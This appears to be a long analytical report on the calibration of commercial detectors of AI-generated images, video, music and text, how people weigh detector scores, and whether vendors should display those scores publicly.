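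Rettinger and colleagues conclude that the scores are poorly calibrated, mainly because the tools were confident when they were wrong. The conclusion is right for this test, but confident errors alone do not prove it, since even a calibrated detector is wrong in about three of every hundred cases it scores at 3%. DecopyAI was wrong in 47 of 103 such cases, far more often than a calibrated detector would be.

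### Commercial products and political deepfakes

In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Purdue University tested both paid and free products. They used 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes that had circulated on social media since 2018, along with real items that people had wrongly called fake. They ran nine commercial image tools and three video tools between 13 and 24 September 2025. Every tool returned a probability, which the researchers used to calculate AUC, but the paper does not report calibration error.

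A model that labelled everything fake was 86.2% accurate on the images, so 200 of the 232 were fake. The published accuracy and miss rates then allow only certain whole numbers of errors. The table gives the counts for six of the tools, two of which processed one image fewer than the rest:

| | AUC | Accuracy | Fakes missed | Real images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is It AI | 0.962 | 89.6% | 24 of 200 | 0 of 31 |
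| Reality Defender | 0.958 | 93.5% | 11 of 199 | 4 of 32 |
| AI or Not | 0.950 | 89.2% | 24 of 200 | 1 of 32 |
| Hive Moderation | 0.945 | 83.6% | 37 of 200 | 1 of 32 |
| Winston | 0.857 | 61.6% | 87 of 200 | 2 of 32 |
| Deepfake Detector | 0.686 | 49.6% | 117 of 200 | 0 of 32 |

The best products did much better on images than the twelve academic detectors in the same test, none of which had an AUC above 0.748. Lin and colleagues suggest that regular updates and more varied training data help explain the difference.

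The data can't show that updates prepare a product for the next generator. Most of the fakes dated from 2023 and 2024, and many were well known, so a vendor could have trained on them or on similar images long before September 2025. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, had an AUC of 0.966 on the images, slightly higher than any of the dedicated tools. It may have matched some of the images to news reports, because the paid chatbots could search the web.

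On video, the products hardly improved on academic detectors. Hive Moderation had the highest AUC of the three products at 0.780, compared with 0.737 for the best academic detector. At its usual threshold, Hive missed 93 of 141 fakes and flagged 3 of 32 real videos. AI or Not missed only 24 fakes but flagged 19 of the real videos. All three were less accurate than labelling every video fake, which would have been right 81.5% of the time.

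Incode's results show that a high accuracy figure can mean little on such an unbalanced set. Its image detector is designed for identity checks and rejects pictures without a large enough face. On the pictures it accepted, it was 91.1% accurate and missed 2.6% of the fakes, but its AUC was only 0.527. Three combinations of image counts fit the accuracy and miss rate. If the AUC and the verdicts came from the same score, the AUC rules out one combination, and in the other two Incode flagged more than half of the real images. The Hacker News (2025) cited the accuracy and low miss rate in promoting the product but left the AUC out of its summary of these results.

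### A test set that buyers should avoid

Journalists and human-rights groups need to know how detectors handle files that have already been edited and shared. Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections* describes a February 2024 test of public detectors on a well-known deepfake of Barack Obama. The tools tested included Hive Moderation, Illuminarty and Deepware Scanner, according to a version of the article published by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. When the testers lowered the video's resolution and cut off the end, one tool labelled it "not a deepfake". This result suggests a weakness, but one altered clip isn't enough to estimate an error rate.

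Microsoft, Northwestern University and the human-rights organisation WITNESS have built a much larger collection, with more than 50,000 items from 43 image generators, 27 video and deepfake generators and 40 speech generators. Roca, Postiglione and colleagues (2025), who describe it in *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics*, publish no results for commercial products. They advise buyers not to use the collection to evaluate such products because they can't stop developers from training on it, a risk that affects every audit that uses public images.

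Microsoft says the collection was last updated in spring 2026. Nearly all of it is fake, so anyone measuring calibration with it would have to add suitable real items. It also includes cases that journalists and activists sent to WITNESS for expert analysis. Some of these are labeled "inconsistent" because the experts could not reach a conclusion, often due to low quality or heavy compression. An audit that leaves out such cases will overstate how well detectors perform on the files where people most need help.

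### Near-zero error rates on text

The strongest evidence in favour of a commercial detector comes from tests of AI-text detectors. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested Pangram, GPTZero, OriginalityAI and an older open-source model. They collected 1,992 passages people wrote before 2020, including news, reviews, blogs, résumés and extracts from novels. Four AI models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) then each wrote a matching set. Jabarian and Imas recorded scores and reported error rates at several thresholds.

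At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI ones, depending on which model wrote them. It also stayed accurate on AI text rewritten with StealthGPT, a tool for evading detection, while GPTZero missed about half or more of the rewritten passages in most categories.

Jabarian and Imas propose that institutions choose a detector by setting a "policy cap", the largest share of human texts they are willing to flag as AI. For a cap of 0.5% on 1,992 human passages, the threshold must be high enough to flag no more than nine. The institution then compares how many AI texts each detector misses at its own threshold. Pangram was the only detector to meet the 0.5% cap without losing much of its ability to catch AI text.

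A cap on the rate of false flags is easier to compare across products than a score, because each product uses its own scale. But its reliability depends on the sample of human texts used to test it. The strictest cap in the paper, 0.01%, allows no false flags in 1,992 passages, yet a detector that meets it could still wrongly flag up to about 0.15% of human texts in wider use.

The same error rates contain some information about calibration. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, they give the share of AI texts among those that scored below 0.1:

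| AI model | Pangram | GPTZero | OriginalityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.2% | 2.8% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.6% | 0.8% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.5% |

A text that OriginalityAI scored below 0.1 had a 1.5% chance of being AI-written when the alternative to a human author was Gemini, and a 23% chance when it was Claude Opus 4. Recalibration can correct this kind of error because the detector still ranked the texts almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.984 in every category. For novels, lowering the threshold to 0.003 cut the share of Claude Opus 4 extracts it missed to 0.2%, while it flagged only 0.25% of the human extracts.

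GPTZero flagged 0.71% of human passages whether the threshold was 0.1 or 0.9, so all of these false positives must have scored at least 0.9. They were rare enough that GPTZero's extreme scores were still roughly correct on this collection.

Pangram's intermediate scores were too low. For each AI model, between 17 and 26 passages scored from 0.1 to 0.5, compared with two human passages, so about nine in ten texts in that range were AI-written. This hardly affects Pangram's average error, because few texts scored in that range.

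### Retests in 2026

Jabarian and Imas did not expect their results to last, and they called for routine public audits. Detectors could miss more text from later AI models and falsely flag more human writing outside the six genres in their study. The good results held in a test from May 2026, *Synthetic Sources?*, which reports that Pangram and GPTZero classified 200 human texts and 200 texts from GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 without an error.

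Detectors missed more AI text when the model had human writing to imitate. In July 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a test in which three newer models each received five passages by an author and wrote new text in the same style. Of 297 such passages, Pangram missed 30, GPTZero 32 and Originality.ai 53. All three caught nearly every passage written from a plain prompt. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, The Decoder reports, but Originality.ai flagged 19, all written before ChatGPT existed.

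The largest retest, *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026), found much bigger gaps. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 versions of AI models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba each reduce scientific abstracts to their main points and expand those points back into abstracts. In September 2026 they sent 400 rewrites per version and 5,000 original abstracts to Pangram 3.3.2 and recorded its labels, not its scores.

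Pangram flagged only one of the 5,000 originals, but the share of rewrites it labelled fully human ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model and the last of the 23 to be released. The correlation between this share and release date was weak and not statistically significant. The share also varied by subject, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences.

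A low false positive rate supports confidence in a detector's flags, but not the same confidence in its passes. Pangram flagged about 20% of the abstracts rewritten by Muse-Glimmer and 0.02% of the originals, so it was still about 1,000 times as likely to flag a rewrite as an original. But in a batch with equal numbers of each, 44% of the abstracts that Pangram labeled human would be AI-written. If the rewrites were GPT-5's, the figure would be 6%.

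Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors to see whether constant retraining would solve the problem. They built one detector for each of the 23 versions and flagged a text if any detector did. Together, the detectors caught 98.6% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites but flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, because each one added a few false alarms. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 34% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though its training data included examples of them.

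Pangram withdrew version 3.3.2 on 30 September 2026, so nobody can now test the version that was audited. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that its successor, Pangram 4, labelled at most a quarter of mathematical passages from GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 as AI or mixed, and only 11% of proofs by GPT-6 Astra. The researchers' own detector caught 27% of these proofs, and 65% after they retrained it with a small amount of text from the new models. As with the recalibration of image detectors, retraining helped only after examples became available.

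### Musicians flagged by AI-music detectors

Music detectors have had the opposite problem with unusual human work. In VICE, *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians* (Boisvert, 2026) relayed reports from Digital Music News that SubmitHub, Let's Submit, TrackVerifier and ACRCloud had flagged human-made songs as AI. Electronic music, including tracks from the 1980s, was affected most, but the tools also flagged darkwave and post-punk songs. Drum machines, sequencers and altered vocals appeared to make a flag more likely.

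The tracks from the 1980s are especially useful evidence because they predate modern music generators. They suggest that the detectors treat some features of electronic production as signs of AI, an error that can occur without any new generator. If a vendor sets its threshold on a general collection of songs, an overall false positive rate of 1% could hide a rate of 10% in a genre that makes up a tenth of the collection.

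Boisvert warns that a false flag could make musicians lose their place on a streaming service, their audience and their income. Independent artists are more at risk because many smaller labels and distributors rely on automated checks, and Bandcamp banned AI-generated music in June 2026. The article doesn't give the number of songs tested or their scores, so it shows that false flags occur but not how often. Running the tools on a few hundred old recordings from each genre would measure how often they occur.

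### What vendors say the number means

Jabarian and Imas found that the outputs of text detectors do not follow a consistent scale. Image and video products also attach different meanings to a percentage:

| Meaning of the number | What 80% would mean | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a fake | 80 of 100 such files are fake | DecopyAI, FaceOnLive |
| Confidence in the verdict | Next to "real", a 20% chance of a fake | BitMind |
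| Share of the content | AI wrote 80% of the text | Pangram 4.1 |
| Ranking only | More suspicious than a file at 70% | Any score without evidence of calibration |

Rettinger and colleagues had to convert BitMind's percentages to compare them with those of the other two tools. A user who switched between these websites could easily mistake 95% next to "real" for near-certainty that the content is fake.

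The number Pangram reports has changed meaning between versions. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) explains that version 2 divided a text into segments, gave each a probability of being AI-written, and produced an overall confidence score and a label. Version 4.1 labels a text human, mixed or AI and reports the share that is AI, according to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026). An AI share of 50% can be a high-confidence estimate that AI wrote half the text, whereas a probability of 50% means that the detector rates human and AI authorship as equally likely. Checking a share requires texts with known proportions of human and AI writing.

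A detector's error rate can also depend on whether a "mixed" label counts as AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on application essays submitted before ChatGPT's release. Both detectors rarely labeled these essays "AI". But when the researchers counted "mixed" as AI and also accepted less confident results, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold. Pangram's rate was also much higher when "mixed" counted as AI. If a vendor quotes the rate for the "AI" label alone, readers who regard any AI use as misconduct still need the rate that includes "mixed".

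Some vendors describe their scores in terms of probability. Jon Gillham, the head of Originality.ai, compared AI detection to weather forecasting in an interview for *How Much Should You Trust AI Detection Tools?* (Wright, 2026). The comparison implies that the scores are calibrated, but in Jabarian and Imas's data, Originality.ai's low scores were not calibrated for three of the four AI models when half the texts were AI-written.

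Pangram says it wrongly identifies text as AI about once in 10,000 times, according to the Atlantic article *America Has a Pangram Problem*. Nakajima and Mizuno found one false flag in 5,000, which is compatible with that rate. But the share of flags that are wrong also depends on how common AI-written text is. At Pangram's claimed rate, if 100 of 10,000 texts are AI-written and the detector catches half of them, about 2% of its flags will be wrong.

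Reality Defender describes its reports for investigators, which include "confidence levels," as suitable for submission to a court. A court would need to know whether a confidence level is a probability and, if so, what base rate it assumes.

### What an audit would have to publish

Accuracy alone gives almost no information about calibration. If 90% of a detector's "fake" verdicts and 90% of its "real" verdicts are right, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero when it scores them 0.9 and 0.1 respectively, but 0.30 when it scores them 0.6 and 0.4.

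Separate counts for real and fake items can sometimes prove that a detector's scores are miscalibrated. Winston returns a probability without a verdict, so its accuracy in the Purdue audit presumably uses a threshold of 0.5. If so, it scored 117 images below 0.5, and 87 of them (74%) were fake. Even if all 117 scored just under 0.5, the expected calibration error (ECE) over all 232 images would be at least 0.12. With the same error rates on a balanced set, only 32% of the images scored below 0.5 would be fake, and the counts could not prove miscalibration.

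An audit would be most useful if it published every item's score alongside its true label, generator and processing history. If the files must stay private, a table of how many real and fake items fell into each score range would be enough for a basic check of calibration. Rettinger and colleagues published the number of images in each of five score ranges, but did not divide them into real and fake. With that division, a reader could calculate the expected calibration error (ECE) and a likelihood ratio for each range, which could then be combined with the base rate of fakes in a newsroom or a court.

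Each generator would need a separate table, as would original and compressed files, because averaging over generators would have hidden the difference between Gemini and Claude Opus 4 in OriginalityAI's scores. Each range also needs enough items. With 140 items in a range, an observed share of 90% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. *Benchmarking and Cross-Platform Evaluation of Public Deepfake Detection Models* tested two public tools on ten fake and ten authentic videos, so one misclassified video changes a tool's false-negative or false-positive rate by ten percentage points.

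An audit should also list the files that a product rejected without assessing, because Incode's figures cover only the pictures it accepted. It needs to give the vendor's definition of the score, the product version, the test date and each generator's release date. To learn whether retraining keeps up with new generators, auditors would have to repeat the test with private samples on the day a generator appears and again after each update. Vendors could help by keeping old versions available, so auditors can tell whether a changed result comes from the product or the files.

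## How people use a score they are shown

A well-calibrated score is useful only if people give it the right weight. They can ignore a correct score or follow a wrong one. Researchers have measured both errors by asking people to judge a video, then showing them a detector's output and letting them change their answer.

### A percentage shown after a first answer

Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2022), in *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind, using the detector that won a large public competition in 2020. According to their 2021 preprint, 304 paid participants and more than 9,000 website visitors took part. Nearly all the paid participants watched 20 videos after reading that half were fake. After each video, they moved a slider between "100% confidence this is NOT a DeepFake" and "100% confidence this is a DeepFake".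 They then saw the detector's percentage and could move the slider again.

Seeing the detector's percentage raised the paid participants' accuracy from 66% to 73%. Their answers became 10.4 points more accurate on average for the 40 videos that the detector classified correctly, but 2.7 points less accurate for the other 10, where it was wrong or undecided. After seeing the percentage, participants moved the slider in only 24% of trials and crossed its midpoint in 12%. The detector was right on 80% of these videos, so the average participant would have done better by copying it. Copying it would have been a poor general policy, though, because it was only 65% accurate on the competition's full test set.

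Participants also saw fake videos of Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin, which the detector gave a 2% and an 8% chance of being fake. Groh and colleagues suggest that it failed because it was trained on face swaps, whereas these videos had altered lip movements. After participants saw the scores, the share who recognised the Kim video as fake fell from 56% to 34%, and the share who recognised the Putin video as fake fell from 70% to 55%. At least 39% of those who had been right about Kim, and 21% of those who had been right about Putin, therefore gave up a correct answer. Some may have had good reasons that the detector could not take into account, such as doubting that either leader would speak in English.

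Two videos are too few to estimate the size of this effect, but they are the closest the experiment comes to testing a new generator. The participants also gave their own answer before they saw the score. Someone who uploads a file to a website may see the score before forming any opinion, and the experiment doesn't show how much the score would influence that person.

### When following advice lowers accuracy

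*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled the deepfake data with nine other datasets, including ones on medical diagnosis and fake hotel reviews, for a total of more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. When the AI's answer differed from a person's, the person adopted it 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. People could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they usually kept their own answer in both cases.

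These rates allow a rough estimate of when advice does harm. If r is the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, the change in accuracy over those cases is

0.34 × r − 0.20 × (1 − r)

This is positive as long as r is above 37%. In the pooled data r was about 62%, so the advice helped. People correctly judged about 78% of the home videos that Postiglione and colleagues collected, and the average detector about 54%. If their errors were independent, the detector would be right in only 24% of disagreements, and showing its verdict would lower people's accuracy by about three points. This is a projection, because the participants saw no detector output, and people might trust a detector less after noticing several mistakes.

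Berger and colleagues propose that a person and the AI each decide independently, with a second person breaking the tie if they disagree. In simulations using the recorded answers, this was 4.5 points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, but it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. The gain depends on the AI usually being right. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than giving advice, so it would be risky for fakes from a generator that the detector often misses.

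### Verdicts, distorted faces and explanations

The way a tool presents its result affects how often people accept it. Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2023), in *Artifact magnification on deepfake videos increases human detection and subjective confidence*, showed some participants a sentence saying that a model estimated the video to be real or fake. Others saw a version of the video in which the flaws in a fake face were exaggerated until the face rippled and warped. The researchers took the "model's" verdicts from the true labels, so they were always right.

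On easy fakes the two formats worked equally well, but on harder ones the distorted faces led to higher accuracy and confidence. These gains came from people changing their answers more often, not from larger changes. Participants who saw the distorted faces still reached only 64% accuracy, although following the display every time would have given 100%. The experiment can't show what happens when a persuasive display is wrong, and Josephs and colleagues warn that such a display could encourage too much trust in an inaccurate detector.

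Explaining a model's decisions has had mixed results. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination* (2022), 1,560 people judged synthetic faces with the help of a model's decisions and heat maps of the regions behind those decisions. Josephs and colleagues report that participants in that experiment who were paired with a 90% accurate model reached only 63% accuracy. *Understanding the Role of Visual Explanations in Human-AI Collaborations* (2026) tested visual explanations of deepfake verdicts on 381 UK residents. The explanations increased accuracy and trust, but participants still often followed wrong advice and rejected correct advice.

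*Show, Don't TELL* (2026), a paper on AI-text detection, argues for explanations because someone who accuses a student of cheating based on a percentage alone can't explain the accusation or defend it at a hearing. An explanation could meet that need even if it did not improve the reader's judgement. But readers' approval is weak evidence that an explanation works. In a survey of 15 people for *LayLens* (2025), a tool that simplifies technical explanations, 80% said using it made them more confident about detecting deepfakes in future. Every image they analysed was manipulated, and the survey did not test whether they had become better at telling fakes from real images.

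A plain label gives no percentage. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) studied "AI-generated" labels on images. The pattern of answers indicated that people relied on the labels, but the labels had no significant effect on their confidence. Only 58% thought the labels had influenced their judgements.

Most evidence on showing people a confidence score comes from other fields and is inconsistent. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), which concerns breast cancer care, cites one study in which confidence scores helped people adjust their trust. It also cites an earlier study by the same researchers in which confidence scores and other explanations brought no improvement.

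### How confident people are without help

A person's initial confidence also affects how much a score changes their mind. Josephs and colleagues found that, with accuracy held constant, participants who were more confident at the start changed their answers less often after seeing the model's verdict (a correlation of −0.39). Initial accuracy made no difference when confidence was held constant. People who are confident but wrong are therefore among the least likely to benefit from a correct score.

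Several studies find that people are overconfident when they judge whether media is synthetic. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026), 136 people without forensic training tried to tell photographs of the kind used in civil disputes, such as damaged cars and spoiled food, from AI-made versions. They rated their confidence from 1 (guessing) to 7 (certain), which the researchers converted to a scale from 50% to 100%. The average rating of 5.18 corresponds to 85%, but only 65% of the answers were right. The calibration error was 0.20, the same as this overall gap, so participants were too confident at practically every level. Higher ratings still went with higher accuracy, which rose from about 30% at a rating of 2 to 82% at a rating of 7.

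In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) asked 110 people to judge whether videos were real or fake, using 40 videos from each of two older collections, and then to judge the same videos again. Participants learned the correct answer after each judgment, but their confidence still exceeded their accuracy by 12 to 13 points. Confidence was measured by a single overall self-rating at the end, so the result doesn't show whether people were more confident about the videos they judged correctly.

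| Study | Material | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Photographs of objects | 65% | 20 points |
| Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues | FakeAVCeleb videos | 66% | 12 points |
| Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues | DFDC videos | 64% | 13 points |
| Postiglione and colleagues | Home videos | 78% | 9 points |

Chen and Goh (2026), in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, report larger calibration errors, with an ECE of 0.32 on deepfakes and 0.24 on real videos. But they calculated these figures for each of their 195 participants and averaged them, and each participant judged only two videos of each kind. With so few answers, even perfect calibration produces a large ECE. Suppose someone is 75% confident about both videos and has a 75% chance of being right about each. The person will get at least one right 94% of the time, leaving a gap of 0.25, and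 both wrong 6% of the time, leaving a gap of 0.75. The average is

0.94 × 0.25 + 0.06 × 0.75 = 0.28

This lies between the two published figures, so they can't establish that the participants were overconfident. The average confidence rating of 3.57 out of 5 can't establish it either, because its meaning depends on how the scale is read. It equals 71% if 5 stands for 100% and the rest of the scale is proportional, and 82% if the scale runs from guessing to certainty. The participants' accuracy was 76%, which is between the two.

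In Chen and Goh's comparison of real and fake videos, participants were right about 79% of the real videos and 72% of the deepfakes, but their average confidence was almost identical (3.57 and 3.56), so it didn't reflect their lower accuracy on the fakes. People aren't always overconfident, however. *Is this real?* found that people judging face images performed no better than chance but reported low confidence when classifying the deepfakes. People this unsure might accept a detector's score more readily, whether or not it was right.

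### Journalists with a detector

Professionals can check a file in other ways, so a score does the most damage if it leads them to stop checking. The University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (2024) describes a role-playing study of this risk, in which 24 US journalists were given invented breaking-news stories and access to DeFake, a detection tool built for journalists. They chose how to verify each video and whether to publish.

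The 24 participants generally began with traditional methods, such as contacting established sources, and turned to the detector when they ran into obstacles or were short of time. They checked videos with a high social or political impact more thoroughly. A few relied too much on the tool, especially when its result matched their first impression. The university's account doesn't give the number who abandoned other checks after seeing a score, and a study of 24 people in invented situations could not produce a reliable rate.

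Agreement between a journalist and a detector can be good evidence, as it was in the audit by Rettinger and colleagues, but the investigator there had judged the images before seeing any scores. If a detector labels nearly all of a new generator's fakes as real, its result will usually match the judgment of a journalist who has been fooled by one. The match would add almost no evidence that the image was real, although the journalist might treat it as confirmation.

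Other studies of professionals mostly concern what they want from a tool. Bezzaoui, Jarvers and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Deepfake Detection Systems*, interviewed experts in several sectors and found that they were concerned about tools that don't show how they reach a result. CSIRO's *Towards an All in One Media Forensics Tool* (2025), the summary of a talk by one of DeFake's developers, draws on studies of 30 US intelligence analysts, the 24 US journalists and 11 journalists in Bangladesh. It concludes that these specialists need one tool for video, audio and images. These findings don't show whether specialists would weigh a score correctly.

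### Misreading a percentage

A reader could take a score of 80% to mean that 80% of a picture is synthetic. None of these experiments measured this error. Groh and colleagues labelled their slider as confidence that "this is a DeepFake", which steered participants away from that reading. The concern comes from other fields, such as weather forecasting, where some people take a 30% chance of rain to mean rain over 30% of the area. Text detectors may encourage the same confusion about images, because some of their percentages do measure the share of a text that is synthetic.

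The idea that people neglect the base rate when reading a detector's score is also an inference, mainly from research on medical tests, where people often overestimate the chance of a rare disease after a positive result. Participants in the experiment by Groh and colleagues knew that half the videos were fake, so the experiment did not test how people use a score when fakes are rare, as they may be in a newsroom.

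Two experiments without a detector suggest how people respond to the frequency of fakes. When Josephs and colleagues reduced the share of fakes from 50% to 20%, the proportion of fakes that participants caught fell from 73% to 55%, mainly because they required stronger signs before calling a video fake. But participants learned the right answer after every video, which users of a detector rarely do. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, participants watched one deepfake and four authentic videos after a warning that at least one was fake. Nearly half flagged more than one video, and only 22% flagged just the deepfake. A vague warning may therefore make people suspicious of real items too. Neither experiment shows whether readers would correct a displayed percentage for the base rate.

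Researchers have partly measured how often people treat a high score as proof. It doesn't seem to be common, since most participants in these experiments kept their own answer even against a perfect model. But an extreme score can override correct judgements, as it did with the Kim and Putin videos, where participants took a very low score as evidence of authenticity. A direct test would check whether people who see a score of 95% answer as if it were 100%. Groh and colleagues grouped their results by whether the detector was right, not by the size of the score, so their averages can't be used to test this.

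### Telling readers that the generator is new

The experiments also don't show whether readers discount a score when they learn that the detector wasn't trained on the generator's output. Participants who saw the scores for Kim and Putin received no such warning. Saniat Javid Sohrawardi, one of DeFake's developers, recommends telling users about conditions that make a tool less accurate, such as poor lighting or heavy compression. The role-playing study doesn't show how much this advice would change the weight journalists give a score.

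An experiment could show everyone the same videos and scores but tell half the participants that the detector had not been tested on the generator. It would need some videos with correct scores and some with incorrect ones, because a warning that made people ignore every score would prevent some errors and cause others. It could also compare a percentage, a phrase such as "probably fake", and "cannot tell" on the same items, which none of these experiments did. The warning would be harder to give outside the laboratory, since the vendor often doesn't know which generator made the file.

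## Whether the public should see the number

Vendors have to choose how to display results before anyone has run such an experiment. They can show the score, replace it with a verdict or a phrase, return nothing when the evidence is weak, or show the result only to specialists. The dispute is mainly about forensic detectors, which look for traces of AI in a file's pixels, sound or wording and don't need a watermark or other marking. Nearly all the detectors discussed so far are forensic.

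### The case against showing it

In March 2021 a video circulated in Myanmar in which a detained politician said he had given gold and cash to Aung San Suu Kyi, the leader the army had overthrown. His face and voice seemed distorted, and many viewers suspected a deepfake. Some of them ran the video through an online detector, which rated it as fake with more than 90% certainty. Sam Gregory, writing for WITNESS (2021), concludes that the video probably wasn't fake. The people who ran the test did not know how such tools work or when they fail, and they had no expert to ask. Gregory calls open tools without support or context "more dangerous than useful".

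A score of 90% looks precise even if nobody has checked its calibration on distorted videos or unfamiliar generators. A detector that wrongly flags real footage also gives the people in it a reason to deny what they did. In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate dismissed a video of his own speech as a deepfake. anlen (2025) points out in *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* that the video showed a large crowd and a sign-language interpreter from several camera angles, which would have been almost impossible to fake. A high fake score from a public website would have helped his denial.

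Even specialists often can't justify a number. WITNESS runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passes suspicious files from journalists and fact-checkers to forensic experts. According to WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection*, 36% of the force's cases gave no reliable result, for reasons such as poor quality or unrepresentative training data. One case was a walkie-talkie recording said to be of commanders in Sudan ordering attacks on civilians. The tools had not been trained on radio audio, so the analysts reported low confidence, whereas a website that shows a percentage for every upload would have shown one for this recording.

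These cases reached the experts because they were difficult or disputed, so 36% is not a failure rate for ordinary files. The cases also don't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the verdict. If the website in the Myanmar case had returned only the word "fake", that would have fed the same suspicion. GIJN's *Spotting Deepfakes in an Election Year* reports a wrong answer given in words, which WITNESS staff found when they tested public tools in February 2024. A downloaded copy of an AI-made phone message in Joe Biden's voice scored 74% for "likely to be fake". When the staff played the message aloud, recorded it and tested the recording, the answer was "highly likely real".

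The WITNESS checklist for judging detection tools, in *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025), notes that fact-checkers frequently struggle to interpret confidence scores. It recommends that vendors explain the scores and doesn't ask them to hide them. It also advises against the labels "real" and "fake", because they express false confidence, so replacing an unexplained percentage with an unexplained verdict would be no improvement. A tool should disclose what kinds of material it was trained on and when it was last updated, and it should warn users about files outside that range. The checklist also recommends removing tools that nobody maintains.

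### The case for showing it

A vendor that hides the score still has to turn it into a verdict, so it must choose a threshold on behalf of every user. The right threshold depends on the harm each error would do. If p is the probability that an item is fake, treating it as fake causes less expected harm when

p > harm of rejecting a real item / (harm of rejecting a real item + harm of accepting a fake)

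Suppose a human-rights group thinks that dismissing genuine footage of an abuse is nine times as harmful as accepting a fake. It should reject a video only when p is above 0.9. A bank that checks voices before large transfers may weigh the errors the other way round, because a needless call to the customer does little harm. It should then call the customer whenever p is above 0.1. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the vendor would wrongly tell the group to reject a video at 0.6 and the bank to trust a voice at 0.3.

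A verdict also makes the result look more certain than it is. Tech Policy Press' *Synthetic Media Policy* stresses that even the best forensic methods can only calculate a likelihood that a file is synthetic or altered.

The argument about thresholds works only if the score is close to the true probability, and after a new generator appears it may no longer be. In the worked example with two bands of scores, half of the items scored around 0.1 were fake after the generator changed. The group would have accepted all these items, and so would a user who saw only the word "real". Hiding the number avoids giving users a falsely precise score, but they would still be wrongly reassured about the fakes.

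The case for showing the number is stronger for people who have to respond to a flag. A student or musician who sees only the verdict can't tell whether their work barely crossed the threshold or scored near the maximum. With the number, they could ask how often genuine work scores that high, or show that saving the file in another format changes the result. At the University of Melbourne, which uses Turnitin's detector of AI-written text, students can see neither the percentage nor the highlighted passages. The university's *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool* attributes this to system constraints and says a high score doesn't automatically lead to an allegation. But a student who does face an allegation will know less about the evidence than the accuser unless staff share the report.

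Showing the score can also make an innocent person's position worse. In Jabarian and Imas's audit, every human-written text that GPTZero wrongly flagged scored at least 0.9. The score would be of little use to such a writer without the detector's false positive rate on similar writing, the threshold and the product version.

Journalists also need the details so that they can explain their findings. WITNESS's *Governing Deepfakes Detection to Ensure Supports Global Needs* argues that the more of a black box a method is, the less useful it is to journalists with sceptical audiences. The article that GIJN republished advises them to state which tools they used, what limits those tools have and how they interpreted the confidence levels. They can't follow that advice if the tool gives them only a verdict.

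### Who should be allowed to run the detector

Restricting access would keep unsupported numbers away from untrained readers. Supporters of restriction also point out that people who make deceptive fakes can test them on a public detector. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil-society groups, named this problem in its 2021 paper *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*. The paper warns that sharing robust detection tools will become harder as synthetic media become more sophisticated and more common.

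Stray, Ovadya and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology*, explain how a forger with access to a detector could upload many slight variations of a fake until one passes. A displayed score makes this easier. If adding grain lowers the score from 0.97 to 0.94, the forger knows that the change helped and can add more. A tool that gave only a verdict would return "fake" both times.

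Their article sets out six levels of access:

| Access | What a forger could do with it |
|---|---|
| Source code and training data | Study the algorithm and find gaps in the training data |
| A program to download | Take it apart and test unlimited variations |
| An open website | Test many variations unless the operator limits use |
| A secured service for vetted users | Test variations through a stolen account until the operator notices |
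| Requests to an organisation that has access | Very little |
| Developer only | Nothing, unless the software leaks |

The article doesn't describe an attack for the last two levels, so those entries in the last column extend its reasoning. To avoid excluding people with few resources, Stray and colleagues propose that groups without access pass difficult files to groups that have it. They also want training and support to accompany the software. Partnership on AI had already argued in *Manipulated Media Detection Requires More Than Tools* that journalists, fact-checkers and human-rights defenders should have both tools and training.

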